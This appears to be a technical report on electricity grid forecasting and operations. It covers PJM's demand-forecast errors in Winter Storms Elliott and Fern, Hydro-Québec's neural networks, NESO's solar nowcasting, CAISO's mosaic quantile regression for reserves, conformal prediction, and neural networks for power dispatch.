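PJM also checked whether the relation between weather and demand had changed, but federal statistics on electric heating showed no shift large enough to explain the miss. Other grid operators' forecasts were also wrong. MRO, a regional reliability body, summarises the official inquiry in *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact to Electric and Natural Gas*, which gives an average error of just below 10% for all the forecasts examined for the two days. It lists inaccurate weather forecasts, changes in customers' behaviour and a lack of data on extreme cold during a holiday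 weekend as reasons. Errors this widespread suggest that the missing data mattered more than PJM's choice of models.

### How much the forecast mattered in Elliott

PJM's preliminary and final figures differ partly because of demand response, the cuts in electricity use that customers had contracted to make. PJM first put Friday's peak at about 135,000 MW after those cuts and 140,000 MW without them. Utility Dive reported that the companies that manage the cuts had told PJM they could deliver 4,336 MW on Friday but delivered only 1,100 MW. With the actual cuts added back, the final peak was 136,010 MW, and PJM lowered its estimate of the forecast error from 10% to about 8%. The day's headline forecast of 127,000 MW was 6.6% below the final peak.

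PJM also revised its supply figures. It first estimated that 155,750 MW had been available for Friday, and later about 158,000 MW. For Saturday morning, it first reported 57,000 MW unavailable, about 47,000 MW from forced outages (sudden failures) and the rest from plants that started late and pumped-storage reservoirs that could not refill. The final report puts the total at 47,000 MW, including about 41,000 MW of forced outages. It also gives Saturday's evening peak as 136,000 MW, which looks like an error, since the preliminary figure was 126,000 MW and the same report gives 120,183 MW for the hour ending at 5 p.m.

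The 158,000 MW available would have exceeded Friday's actual peak by about 22,000 MW. But forced outages grew from about 12,000 MW that morning to as much as 34,500 MW in the evening, which used up the whole surplus.

A better forecast could have helped only by leading PJM to start more plants. About 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants had not been called in time, and some of those would probably have failed too. Among units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5% had a forced outage during it.

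PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023) put the penalties for plants that failed to deliver at \$1.8 billion, so their owners had a reason to blame the forecast and PJM had a reason to play down its role. Sotkiewicz argued that PJM committed extra plants too late and that most fuel shortages came from poor coordination between the gas and electricity schedules. This is plausible because a gas plant called late may be unable to buy fuel, so a low forecast can indirectly cause an outage.

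The low forecast can explain only part of the capacity that was unavailable during Elliott. Romero Luna (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, put fuel-related outages at the height of Elliott at about 9,500 MW and equipment problems at 28,000 MW. Even if the low forecast had caused every fuel-related outage and kept all 3,000 MW of slow plants idle, it would account for 12,500 MW, less than half of the capacity lost to equipment problems.

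PJM got through Winter Storm Elliott without blackouts, but utilities in the Southeast had to cut off more than 5,400 MW of customer demand (FERC and NERC, *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott*, 2023). It was the largest controlled blackout on record in the eastern grid. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the continent's reliability body, attributed it to a shortage of generation.

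### Winter Storm Fern

Three years later, PJM made the opposite error and forecast too much demand. On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, it forecast 147,347 MW for the morning of January 27, which would have beaten the record of about 144,000 MW set the previous January. Demand during the event peaked at 140,049 MW on January 29.

The demand forecast was wrong mainly because the weather forecast was wrong. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) shows that Tuesday's effective temperature, which accounts for wind, was 6°F warmer than forecast. PJM had estimated that two extra degrees of cold would add about 2,000 MW of demand, so a six-degree error would explain about 6,000 MW. The demand forecast for Tuesday was at least 7,300 MW too high, because it exceeded the highest demand of the whole event by that amount. The remaining 1,300 MW or more had other causes.

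School and government office closures are hard for PJM to include in its day-ahead forecast. PJM has to publish the forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., just before the morning peak. The announcements have no common format, and PJM finds it hard to convert them into megawatts. Remote work has also made closures more common. Even a model that had learned the effect of closures from past storms could lack the next day's announcements when the forecast was due.

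Forecasts usually improve as the day approaches, but weekend gas trades as a package, so PJM had to commit gas plants by 9 a.m. on Friday for the whole period up to Tuesday morning. Waiting would not have helped much. According to Smith and Kimmel, even the forecast from the evening before was 7.65% too high for Tuesday's peak and 5.41% too high for Wednesday's. The MAPE for January was still only 1.73% over all hours and 1.87% at the daily peak, so the monthly average gave little sign of these errors.

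When a grid operator orders a plant to run and the market does not cover the plant's costs, the operator makes up the difference with a payment called uplift. Romero Luna put uplift at \$805 million for the ten days from January 24 to February 2, or about \$27 for each megawatt-hour customers used, on top of an average real-time price of \$290. The forecast error cost money, but less than the uplift total might suggest.

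PJM would have ordered many of these plants to run even with a perfect forecast. About 9,000 MW of plants cannot start reliably between 10°F and 20°F, so they must be running before the cold arrives. Gas supply was also uncertain, and on January 27 prices at some trading points passed \$100 per million British thermal units. PJM had scheduled plants early in the cold spells of 2024 and 2025 for similar reasons. Romero Luna credited this caution with reducing fuel-related outages from about 9,500 MW at the height of Elliott to about 1,600 MW at the height of Fern.

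Fifty-one units in the Chicago area received 31% of the total paid, and ten large recipients elsewhere received another 34%. To find how much of the \$805 million the forecast caused, someone would have to rerun the commitment decisions with actual demand and the same fuel and cold-start limits, then compare the payments.

### Hydro-Québec's neural networks

Hydro-Québec, the utility that runs Québec's grid, has reported better results in unusual weather. According to Thomas, in *Redefining load forecasting and management*, it tested a simple neural network on one substation in 2018 and put deep neural networks into production in October 2023. The deep networks are now its main models, but it still runs two older ones so that staff can investigate large disagreements between old and new. The older models are conventional statistical models, with several dozen functions and hundreds of parameters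 that staff adjust regularly. According to Hydro-Québec's *Annual Review 2024*, its energy traders and the department that plans the system's operation use its AI forecasts.

During a heatwave on May 22, 2024, demand did not drop as it usually does. The older of the two conventional models forecast the usual drop, and an operator had to correct its forecast by 1,500 MW. The neural networks correctly forecast that demand would not drop. A one-degree change in temperature in Montréal can shift demand by 100 MW, according to a talk by Hydro-Québec's Stéphane Dellacherie reported by LF Energy (2024), an open-source software group. At that rate, the correction was as large as the effect of a 15-degree temperature error there.

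Dellacherie also said that the networks had forecast spikes in demand at −40°C and had reduced human intervention in forecasting by 95%. Sylvain Clermont, who led a United Nations case study of the system, told Thomas that the old and new models are both accurate on a typical day. Their accuracy differs on unusual days, which Clermont said are becoming more frequent.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. Hydro-Québec chose the day, and its account omits the performance of the newer of the two conventional models, which may have done just as well. A 95% drop in intervention saves work, but it indicates accuracy only if staff were right to intervene less. PJM also had neural networks, including two for sudden changes in the weather, and its forecast still missed Elliott's peaks by 8% and 9%. An approver should therefore ask for every model's errors on all past days of extreme weather before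 accepting that neural networks forecast such days better.

### When customers change their behaviour

The 2020 pandemic changed electricity demand without any unusual weather. People stayed at home, industries shut down, and grid operators had no similar event to learn from, as Clermont pointed out. Most demand models had no input for closed offices, so their inputs for a mild Tuesday in April looked ordinary even when the offices were closed.

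Training on data from an unusual period can make later forecasts less accurate. If PJM's three-year training window ran up to Winter Storm Elliott, almost all of its data came from the pandemic and the recovery, including the Christmases of 2020 and 2021. PJM did not name this as a cause of its forecast error. A developer could test whether it contributed by retraining the models without those years and forecasting demand for the storm again.

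Other changes are permanent. IESO, Ontario's grid operator, lists new large loads such as greenhouses and industrial customers among its short-term forecasting problems. A data centre that always draws 1,000 MW is relatively easy to forecast. A model trained before it opened will forecast demand 1,000 MW too low in every hour, but a model that uses yesterday's demand as an input will correct part of the error within a day. Facilities that train AI models are harder to forecast because their consumption depends on when jobs start and stop.

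A new site has little demand history. One possible solution is to train a single model on many sites, so that it can apply patterns from older sites to newer ones. In *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025) studied such models on Alberta's transmission grid, including how they respond to gradual changes in demand.

Flexible loads add a feedback loop. Suppose 3,000 MW of data centres switch off whenever the price is high. A high demand forecast raises the expected price, the data centres switch off, and the forecast turns out 3,000 MW too high. If the model learns from that error and forecasts 3,000 MW less the next day, the price stays low, the data centres stay on, and the new forecast is 3,000 MW too low. Grid operators can avoid this by forecasting underlying demand and customers' response to prices separately, as ERCOT does when it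 forecasts large flexible loads on their own.

That approach needs accurate records of the response. If PJM had kept its preliminary estimate for Elliott, it would have recorded a peak of 140,000 MW instead of 136,010 MW, and future models would have trained on the wrong figure. Better control of the loads may help. In December 2025, National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, tested software from Emerald AI that slows non-urgent data centre work when the grid is under strain. Such software is also designed to bring the load back gradually, which makes the return easier to forecast.

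Rooftop solar changes the relation between sunshine and demand a little every month. Suppose a region adds 1,000 MW of panels a year and the model trains on the last three years. The average installed capacity in the training data is then 1,500 MW below today's. If panels produce 70% of their capacity on a sunny noon, a model with no information about them will forecast demand about 1,050 MW too high. On a dark day, this error almost disappears. Giving the model an estimate of current solar output, as PJM does, removes most of the error if the estimate is up to date.

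### Detecting a shift and adapting to it

Retraining on a short, recent period keeps a model up to date with data centres and solar panels, but that period may contain no severe storm. Extending it adds more storms but also outdated behaviour. Monthly retraining helped in the German comparison, but that is evidence about gradual change. It would have done little for PJM in Elliott, since November's data contained no comparable cold. Citing Elliott as motivation, EPRI has proposed data augmentation, which adds artificially varied examples to the training data. These examples help only if their creators correctly guess how customers behave in a storm.

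Similar-day methods can use much older data because they need only one good match. Sotkiewicz pointed to January 30, 2014, a very cold day with a peak of 136,437 MW. Using that peak as the forecast for December 23 would have come within 0.3% of the final figure. But Sotkiewicz chose that day after the event. January 7 of the same winter, another very cold day, peaked at 142,980 MW and would have given a forecast 5% too high. Sotkiewicz advised ignoring the calendar and looking at the weather, which would have put Saturday's forecast about 4% too high. That error is smaller than PJM's and in the safer direction. A fair test would fix the matching rule in advance and apply it to every cold spell on record.

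An adaptive model corrects itself from its latest errors. In a simple version, the correction $b_t$ after day $t$ combines the previous correction with that day's average error $e_t$ before correction:

$$b_t = 0.8\,b_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t$$

If a data centre adds a constant 1,000 MW of demand, this correction removes 89% of the resulting error after ten days. The second XGBoost model that improved PJM's forecast for Dominion is a more elaborate version of this correction.

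The latest forecast errors can be a poor guide during a storm. On the morning of Friday, December 23, 2022, demand was below PJM's forecast, and an automatic correction based on that error would have lowered Saturday's forecast, as PJM's staff did by judgement. Once the cold had arrived, updates reduced the error for Saturday's peak from 8.3% to 1.4% in the last 12 hours, too late for plants that need a day's notice.

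To detect a lasting shift, staff can add up the errors. The cumulative sum method starts at zero, adds each day's error minus an allowance $k$, and returns to zero whenever the total would turn negative:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-k)$$

An alarm sounds when $S_t$ passes a limit $h$. Suppose daily errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 1,500 MW, and demand rises permanently by 1,000 MW. With $k$ at 500 MW and $h$ at 6,000 MW, the alarm takes about 11 days on average to sound and gives a false alarm about once every four months, provided that errors on successive days are independent. Lowering $h$ makes the alarm sound sooner but causes more false alarms. The method would suit lasting changes in demand, such as those caused by a new data centre or a pandemic, but a two-day storm would be over before the alarm sounded.

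For storms, a warning has to come from the inputs, before any error has occurred. Checking each input against its past range is not enough, because the combination may be what is new. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance $D$, which takes account of how inputs normally vary together:

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ holds the average of each input, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the inputs vary and how closely they move together. For example, the inputs might be the temperature now and the temperature 12 hours ago, normally distributed with a winter average of 35°F, a standard deviation of 12°F and a correlation of 0.9. If both temperatures are 10°F, $D$ is 2.1, and about one winter hour in ten is at least that unusual. If it is 10°F now and was 39°F 12 hours ago, a drop as large as Elliott's, $D$ is 5.5, and about one winter hour in three million is at least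 that unusual, although neither temperature would set off a warning on its own.

Such a warning shows that the forecast is unreliable but does not provide a better one. It would have added little during Winter Storm Elliott, because PJM's control room operators had already scheduled extra capacity knowing that the forecast was uncertain. It would be more useful where a forecast goes straight into scheduling software without human review.

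An out-of-range warning also doesn't help when the weather forecast is wrong. The temperatures that PJM's vendors forecast for Fern were only 2°F colder than on the record day a year earlier, so the model had good data for them. Comparing the vendors' forecasts would reveal an error only if they disagreed. PJM is looking for ways to account better for closures in its forecasts. It could run the model with and without likely closures and give the control room operators both results before the 1 p.m. deadline.

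## Forecasting wind and solar power and setting reserves

On a grid with many wind farms and solar panels, operators need to forecast wind and solar output as well as demand, because other plants and storage have to supply the difference, called net load. If clouds cut solar output by 2,000 MW, those other sources must supply 2,000 MW more, just as if demand had risen. Operators therefore size part of their reserves by how far net load might depart from its forecast.

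### From weather to megawatts

Forecasts of wind and solar output more than a few hours ahead start from a weather forecast of wind speed at turbine height, sunlight at ground level and temperature. A second model, trained on the plant's past weather and output, converts these into megawatts. For the next few hours, recent observations are often more useful than a weather forecast. These include live readings of the plants' output and successive satellite images, which show where the clouds are and which way they are moving.

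Converting a wind speed forecast into a power forecast magnifies errors, because the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed. If the forecast is 8 metres per second and the wind blows at 7, the speed is 12.5% below forecast but the power is 33% below it, since $(7/8)^3 = 0.67$. Once the turbines have reached full output, the same error in speed makes no difference to the power they produce. A wind power forecast's average error therefore depends heavily on how often the wind during the test was in the range where output changes with speed.

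A project by Britain's grid operator, NESO, and the non-profit Open Climate Fix, which began in 2021, is one of the better documented trials of a learned solar forecast. Open Climate Fix trains deep neural networks on satellite images, weather forecasts and generation data. According to NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2025), the best national forecast at the end of the design stage had an average error of 233 MW up to two hours ahead, compared with 650 MW for NESO's existing forecast. The later working version was about 40% more accurate than the existing forecasts over zero to eight hours.

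NESO adopted the tool for daily operations in November 2025. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) describes it as 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's previous tools, which is the ratio of 650 to 233. If "40% more accurate" means 40% less error, the ratio over eight hours is about 1.7. Buyers should ask for the accuracy figure at the horizon they use to make decisions, since two hours' notice is too short to start a slow plant.

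pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) explains that the control room uses the forecast to help decide how much reserve to buy. The developer estimates the saving at £30 million a year. Checking that estimate would require comparing reserve purchases and shortfalls under the old and new forecasts in similar weather.

NESO also recorded faults unrelated to forecasting skill. One bug caused results to differ between a local machine with several processors and a cloud machine with one. The service was available more than 99.5% of the time, but that still allows up to 44 hours of downtime a year, so the control room needs a fallback.

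### Ice, storms, snow and rooftop panels

Some of the worst errors occur when the weather forecast is right but the usual relationship between weather and output does not hold. Ice on a turbine's blades distorts their shape and unbalances the rotor, so output drops or the turbine shuts down. Icing depends on moisture as well as temperature, so a model that uses only wind speed and temperature may forecast high output on a cold, damp, windy day when the whole wind farm has stopped. In a mild climate, the training data may also contain hardly any cases of icing. One storm can ice every wind farm in a region, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

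Turbines also shut down in very strong wind to prevent damage, typically at about 25 metres per second. If the wind forecast for a 500 MW farm is 24 metres per second at every turbine, with a shared, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2 metres per second, the chance of a shutdown is about 31%. A model trained on squared error will therefore forecast close to the average output of 346 MW. But the farm will almost certainly produce either 500 MW or nothing, so the probability of a shutdown would be more useful to the control room.

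Snow on solar panels can hold output near zero under a clear sky. When the snow slides off, output may jump within minutes. The timing depends on the tilt of the panels and the temperature of the glass. Satellite images can add to the forecast error because snow on the ground and cloud both look white. If nobody labels the snowy days in the training data, the model learns that bright sunshine sometimes produces no power.

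Most rooftop solar panels are unmetered, so NESO scores its solar forecasts against an estimate of actual output, called PVLive. NESO found that PVLive's national figure does not equal the sum of its regional figures, so the project built a separate national model. If PVLive is 500 MW too low on sunny days, a model trained on it will tend to be 500 MW too low as well. This bias will not lower the model's score and will appear only as an unexplained error in the demand forecast.

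### From a forecast to a reserve requirement

To set reserves, the grid operator needs to know how wrong the forecast might be. A quantile forecast gives the level that the actual value should stay below with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of cases in which the actual value stayed below that level. A forecast is calibrated if its coverage matches the stated probability, so that actual values stay below its 90th percentiles 90% of the time and below its medians half the time.

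Small differences in coverage can greatly change how often reserves fall short. An upward requirement is the capacity held ready in case net load is higher than forecast. If it is meant to be enough in 95% of hours, it will fall short in 438 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If true coverage is 90%, it will fall short in 876 hours, twice as many.

One way to produce the limit is to run the forecasting model many times on slightly different versions of the weather forecast and look at the spread. NESO has tested this for solar power with 50 versions, and estimated that a national forecast would take about 25 minutes. Another way is quantile regression, which fits an equation directly to the chosen percentile. For a target probability $\tau$, an actual value $y$ and a forecast limit $q$, the fitting procedure minimises the total of

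$$L_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\(1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

With $\tau$ at 0.975, each megawatt above the limit counts 39 times as much as each megawatt below it. The same lopsided penalty turns the costs of shortage and surplus into a demand schedule, but here the operator usually sets the percentile as a matter of policy.

The limit must apply to net load as a whole. Suppose errors in demand, wind and solar are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 600, 800 and 500 MW. The three separate 97.5th percentiles add up to about 3,720 MW, but the 97.5th percentile of the combined error is only about 2,190 MW because large errors in all three rarely coincide. An operator who assumes independence will hold too little reserve on days when one weather system causes errors in all three forecasts.

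### California's mosaic regression

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs a market every 15 minutes and another every five. Its real-time requirement for flexible capacity covers uncertainty, which it defines as the difference between the net load forecast in the five-minute market and the earlier forecast in the 15-minute market. The same kind of calculation is part of an hourly test for each area in the Western Energy Imbalance Market, which trades power in real time across much of the West. An area that fails may face limits on its imports, so an inflated requirement can cost it money.

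Until February 2023, CAISO used what it called the histogram method. It took past errors for the same hour, from the previous 40 weekdays or 20 weekend days, and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The requirement therefore ignored the day's weather. Its replacement, mosaic quantile regression, takes account of the current forecasts. CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (2023) sets out the steps. Three quantile regressions first estimate the extreme errors in demand, solar and wind from the forecast of each. The software combines the results into one number, the mosaic variable $M$, and a final regression converts it into the requirement $U$:

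$$U = a + bM + cM^2$$

Each hour of the day has its own equation, with separate versions for weekdays and for weekends and holidays. CAISO refits the coefficients daily on a rolling sample of 180 days. The method is statistical learning but not a neural network, and its final equation has only three adjustable numbers.

Before the launch, Zhou (2022) argued in *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)* that the change would provide similar coverage with less capacity on average. The Department of Market Monitoring, CAISO's market watchdog, then compared the methods on data from February to September 2023, using the same 180-day sample for both. The results below are for the 15-minute market and the group of areas that had passed the hourly test. The shortfall is the average amount by which uncertainty exceeded the requirement when the requirement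 was too small.

| Hours and direction | Coverage: mosaic / histogram | Requirement (MW): mosaic / histogram | Shortfall (MW): mosaic / histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours, upward | 96% / 97% | 1,367 / 1,510 | 320 / 310 |
| All hours, downward | 96% / 97% | 1,243 / 1,363 | 465 / 456 |
| 4–9 p.m., upward | 95% / 96% | 1,765 / 1,801 | 424 / 375 |
| 4–9 p.m., downward | 97% / 98% | 1,308 / 1,352 | 382 / 319 |

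Mosaic reduced the upward requirement by 9% over all hours but by only 2% in the evening, when solar output fades and flexible capacity is most valuable. *Mosaic design evaluation* (2023) pointed out that the evening reduction lowered coverage by one percentage point and made shortfalls 13% larger.

The coverage figures appear to meet CAISO's target but fall short of it. CAISO wanted 95% of outcomes to fall between the upper and lower limits, so each limit should hold 97.5% of the time. At 96%, the upward limit fails in 4% of intervals instead of 2.5%, or about 350 hours a year instead of 219. If upward and downward misses rarely coincide, both limits held in only about 92% of intervals.

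### Why the regression added so little

The Department of Market Monitoring tested how much the mosaic variable contributed by replacing it with random numbers and rerunning the regression. In most hours, the average requirements were close to those calculated with the real variable. When its input is useless, a quantile regression predicts the overall percentile of past errors, which is the histogram method. The real variable made a difference mainly between 7 and 11 a.m., when it changed the requirement by about 500 MW and somewhat reduced coverage.

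There was also very little data to learn from. A 180-day sample gives about 514 quarter-hours for a weekday equation and 205 for a weekend one. Only 2.5% of these lie above the 97.5th percentile, so about 13 observations largely determine the weekday limit and about five the weekend limit. A bigger model would not solve this problem and could easily make it worse. The department suggested pooling several hours of the day, which would at least add extreme cases.

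With so few points, the data barely constrain the fitted curve outside their range. Before CAISO applied its caps, the calculated requirement ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW. In magnitude, the lower figure is about five times the peak demand of the whole western grid in July 2026. The department noticed that summer demand forecasts often lay far outside the range of the previous 180 days. The squared term amplifies the effect of this distribution shift. If it adds 100 MW at one distance from the centre of the data, it adds 900 MW at three times that distance.

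One of the department's objections seems mistaken. The first three regressions predict the error $Y-X$ from the forecast $X$, where $Y$ is the later forecast. The department argued that having $X$ on both sides makes the slope unrelated to uncertainty. But once $X$ is known, subtracting it merely shifts the answer:

$$Q_\tau(Y-X\mid X)=Q_\tau(Y\mid X)-X$$

The slope measures how the extreme error grows with the forecast, which is what CAISO wanted to know. The random-number test and the sample sizes are much stronger evidence against the method.

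The most worrying findings for an approver are about the process. The data CAISO used to choose the model were calculated by subtracting the forecast for the wrong interval, so its pre-launch comparison of methods was unreliable. The vendor also did not give CAISO the regression's diagnostics. Neither problem comes from the choice of algorithm, so either could also occur with a neural network.

### What California changed

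The department recommended returning to the histogram method while CAISO developed something better, but CAISO kept mosaic quantile regression. In CAISO's *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis* (2024), staff maintained that mosaic improved on the alternatives but conceded that small samples hurt weekend coverage. Coverage rose when they pooled weekdays and weekends. It rose again with symmetric sampling, which combines the last 90 days with the 90 days that followed the same date a year earlier, so that a July equation can use data from the previous August. CAISO's *Imbalance Reserves Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (2025) reports mixed results from later trials of other sampling schemes, with coverage in several areas falling below the 97.5% target.

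The caps still reduced the upward figure in about 7% of test intervals and the downward figure in about 9%, according to CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Metrics Report covering Q3 2025* (2025). In most of these cases, the regression's result fell outside the 1st to 99th percentile range of past errors for that hour. When the result is negative, a floor sets the requirement at 0.1 MW, which leaves an area with almost no allowance for error.

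The same report describes a fault that retraining on the existing data would not fix. CAISO fits the equations to errors that develop over 45 to 55 minutes, but the hourly test applies them to forecasts up to about 100 minutes old. Coverage is much lower in the last quarter of the hour than in the first because errors have had longer to grow.

On May 1, 2026, CAISO extended the method to the day-ahead market through imbalance reserves, which cover changes in net load between the day-ahead and real-time markets. ESIG's *An Imbalance Reserve Product to Manage Uncertainty* (2024) describes an upward requirement at the 97.5th percentile, but CAISO launched the product at the 90th. If errors are normally distributed, that cuts the requirement by about a third. In its *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation* (2026), the Department of Market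 Monitoring supported the lower figure because it feared that a high requirement in an untried market would raise prices. At the 90th percentile, 876 hourly exceedances a year are expected, so coverage has to be judged against that target.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, put payments for the new reserves at about \$10.6 million for the first three months. Staff also added less capacity by hand. CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026) lists manual adjustments in 139 hours of July 2026, down from 452 in July 2025. The drop does not establish that the requirement is well calibrated, and CAISO attributes part of the drop to sharing resources with PacifiCorp, a neighbouring utility that joined the day-ahead market on the same day.

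### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of adding a margin to any model's forecast, including a neural network's, with a guarantee about coverage. The developer sets aside $n$ past cases that the model did not train on and records how far the actual value exceeded the forecast in each. If the tolerated rate of misses is $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest of these errors, where

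$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 199 past cases and a tolerance of 5%, $k$ is 190. If the next case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 200 errors is equally likely, its error has the same chance of taking any place in the ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10 in 200, or 5%.

California's histogram method was already similar to this procedure, since it also took a percentile of recent errors. The procedure can also correct a quantile regression. The developer records how far past values exceeded the regression's limit, then adds the appropriate percentile of those excesses to the limit. On stable data, this correction would raise mosaic's upward coverage from 96% to about 97.5%, but it would also increase the reserve requirement.

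The guarantee weakens when conditions change, because a new error is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the past errors. Suppose a region adds solar panels and its normally distributed forecast errors grow by 28%. A margin that used to cover 95% of hours now covers 90%, so errors exceed it twice as often. Icing has a similar effect if the past cases don't include any.

Even without a lasting change, weather errors come in runs. The Department of Market Monitoring found a correlation of 0.78 between net load errors 15 minutes apart and 0.4 between errors an hour apart, falling to 0.08 after three hours. A large error in one quarter-hour is therefore likely to be followed by another, which drains reserves faster than the same number of scattered errors. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so a margin can reach 95% coverage while covering 96% of ordinary days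 and only 60% of the few most dangerous ones. Similarly, CAISO's staff found in *Capturing net load uncertainty* (2023) that the mosaic and histogram methods had comparable coverage over long periods but differed widely on the days when supply was shortest.

Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the tolerance after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next margin. With a 5% target, it takes 19 successes to undo one miss. Over a long period, these adjustments keep the rate of misses near the target even if conditions drift. But the margin widens only after a miss, so in the first hours of an ice storm, reserves would still be sized for ordinary weather.

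## Using neural networks to schedule and dispatch power plants

Grid operators use optimisation software to decide which plants to start and how much each should produce, given a forecast of net load and a reserve requirement. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate this software, mainly because it can be slow. The best networks produce dispatches that cost within 1% of the software's, but such a dispatch can still overload a power line.

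### The dispatch problem

In its simplest form, dispatch chooses the output $p_i$ of each plant to minimise total cost:

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_i c_i\,p_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i = D,\qquad p_i^{\min}\le p_i\le p_i^{\max},\qquad |f_\ell(p)|\le F_\ell$$

Here $c_i$ is the plant's cost per megawatt-hour, $D$ is demand, $f_\ell(p)$ is the resulting flow on line $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is that line's limit.

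Suppose a city needs 150 MW. A distant plant sells power at \$20 per megawatt-hour over a line with a limit of 100 MW, and a local plant charges \$50. The cheapest permissible dispatch takes 100 MW from the distant plant and 50 MW from the local one, and costs \$4,500 an hour. Suppose a neural network instead outputs 102 MW and 48 MW. Supply still equals demand, but the dispatch overloads the line, which is why it costs only \$4,440, or 1.3% less than the optimum. Each megawatt above the limit replaces \$50 power with \$20 power, and so appears to save \$30 an hour.

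A buyer who scores models on cost alone will therefore reward violations. Some studies report only the size of the cost gap, without its sign, which makes an impossibly cheap dispatch look slightly expensive. A negative gap does not prove a violation, because the conventional solver that supplies the reference cost may not have found the true optimum, as *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (2026) notes. Determining whether a dispatch violates the limits requires checking them directly.

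The problem above is easy when flows depend linearly on plant output. This version, called DC optimal power flow, assumes constant voltages and no losses. In the full version, AC optimal power flow, the solver must also choose voltages, and the flow between two nodes depends on the product of their voltages and on the sine and cosine of the difference between their voltage angles. The solver refines an approximate answer step by step, and can need many more steps when the grid is under strain. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard solver took 24 seconds on a synthetic Texas grid at normal demand and 83 seconds after demand rose by less than 10%.

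Unit commitment is slow for a different reason. Each plant is either on or off, so the solver cannot move gradually towards a better answer. Ten plants over 24 hours allow $2^{240}$ schedules, a number with 73 digits. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but not always fast enough. In *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), the unaided solver reached its time limit on 42% of the test problems.

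### Four ways to use a prediction

The most direct method trains a network on thousands of solved cases, with demand at each node as the input and the optimal plant outputs as the answer. The trained network uses only multiplication, addition and a few simple functions, so it responds in milliseconds. However, nothing in this calculation enforces the line limits. Bhan and colleagues describe how, in the AC version, the permissible dispatches can also form separate regions, and a small change in demand can move the optimum from one region to another. An ordinary neural network changes its output continuously, so it has to pass through dispatches between the regions that break a limit.

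Another method predicts which constraints bind, meaning which limits the optimal dispatch will reach. If the network correctly predicts that the line to the city will be full, the calculation assigns 100 MW to the distant plant and the remaining 50 MW to the local one, which is the optimum. If it wrongly predicts that the line will have spare capacity, the calculation takes all 150 MW from the distant plant and overloads the line by 50%.

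A warm start gives the network's prediction to a conventional solver as its starting point. For example, the solver could start from predicted outputs of 102 and 48 MW for two plants and move to 100 and 50 MW. A poor prediction wastes time, but the solver still enforces the limits.

Repair adjusts the prediction until it obeys the limits, without searching for the lowest cost. Here it would cut the distant plant to 100 MW and raise the local one to 50 MW, which happens to be the cheapest dispatch. But if the network had predicted 90 and 60 MW, repair would change nothing because those outputs already obey the limits, and the dispatch would cost \$4,800, or 6.7% more than the cheapest.

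All four differ from training a demand forecast on decision costs, where a conventional optimiser still makes the dispatch.

### Worst cases on a fixed network

Test results can greatly understate how badly a neural network may violate a limit. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to solve DC optimal power flow on seven test grids of up to 300 nodes. They generated 100,000 cases for each grid, with demand at each node between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On the 118-node grid, the largest line overload in any of these cases was 15.6 MW.

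They then searched for the worst case mathematically. Each unit in their neural networks outputs either zero or its own input, so an optimisation program can represent it with an on/off variable and find the demand pattern that causes the largest violation anywhere in the permitted range. For the 118-node grid, which has a maximum demand of 4,242 MW, that violation was 510.8 MW, about 33 times the largest in the data. The networks for the 300-node grid showed the same false saving as the example above. Their average cost was 0.02% below the optimum, but the worst line overload in each test case averaged 96 MW.

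The worst violations occurred at the edges of the training range. When Venzke and colleagues kept the same networks but considered only demand between 68% and 92% of the maximum, the worst violations on three grids fell to less than a fifth of their former size. As a precaution, developers can therefore train a model on a wider range of demand than it will handle in use, although a severe storm may still push demand outside the training range.

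*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to the AC version of the problem and to grids of up to 793 nodes. It compared two designs. The first predicts plant outputs and the voltages at the plants, then uses a conventional program to calculate the rest of the network. It ran 40 to 140 times as fast as a conventional optimiser. The second predicts the voltage at every node and calculates everything else from those voltages with simple arithmetic. It ran 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the optimiser. Both stayed within about 4% of the optimal cost.

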